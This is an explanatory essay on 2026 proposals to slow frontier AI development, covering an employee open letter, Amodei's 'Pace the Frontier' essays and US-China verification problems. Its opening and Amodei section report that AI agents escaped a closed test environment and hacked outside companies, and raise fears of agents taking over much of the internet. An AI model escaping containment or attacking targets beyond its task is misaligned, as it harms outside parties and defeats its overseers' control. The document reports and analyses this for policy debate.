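By the summer of 2026, some of the people building AI were asking for ways to slow it down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the events that led to this. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development. It said its AI, Claude, now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

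A week later, more than 1,200 employees of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The tools would be for slowing development if that became necessary, and the employees were not asking for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement.

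The letter's central request does not depend on the United States staying ahead. Tools for checking who is training a large model would help whichever country was more worried about the other. The signatories addressed the US government rather than the UN, but their employers were based in the United States, and its government could act on the letter most quickly.

### Amodei's two essays

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI progress was speeding up because AI increasingly helped to build its own successors, and that in the OpenAI incident a group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety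 research could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with legal help from governments where necessary. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

His second essay turned this into an outline for American legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks the government for the following:

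- mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits
- evaluators working inside the companies
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one
- the power to block training that is too risky

Amodei also delayed Anthropic's next large training run by at least six weeks. Competitors can keep working during the delay, so one company acting alone can set an example but probably can't slow the field much.

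Both of Amodei's essays assume a lead for the United States, or at least for democracies. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". In November he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and recommended coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. He wants outsiders to check how American companies build AI, but he does not propose giving other countries shared ownership or a vote.

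Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run competing AI companies, supported the September proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

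Anthropic could benefit from rules that are expensive for smaller competitors to follow. But a company that is ahead also loses the most by slowing down, and some of the rules would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. Karpf's objection is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, but it does not show that the rules are unnecessary.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

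Amodei's plan would be easiest to carry out if the United States had a large lead that China could not close. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. If that meant tighter limits on chips, the threat could give China more reason to agree, but it could also convince China that it needs its own supply, which would weaken later threats.

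Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint can last, but in the arrangement they studied, the leader loses its lead. It stops at a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, while the follower continues at full speed until it catches up. The two then advance together. Fudenberg and Koh modeled firms, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a lasting slowdown might require the United States to let China catch up, which export controls are meant to prevent.

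An American official might accept a tie with China if the alternative was a serious risk of losing control of AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) would not, and in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* they stress how much AI could add to a state's power. People who think a catastrophe is unlikely and Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad will agree with them, but anyone who thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely has reason to accept a tie, provided that China stops when it draws level.

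That condition makes verification more important than goodwill. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if the two countries agreed on warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each would need enough confidence that the other was also constrained. In 1972, satellites could provide some of that confidence about missiles, but they cannot show what a data centre is training. After the Chinese president's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other, but neither could use it to check that the other had slowed down.
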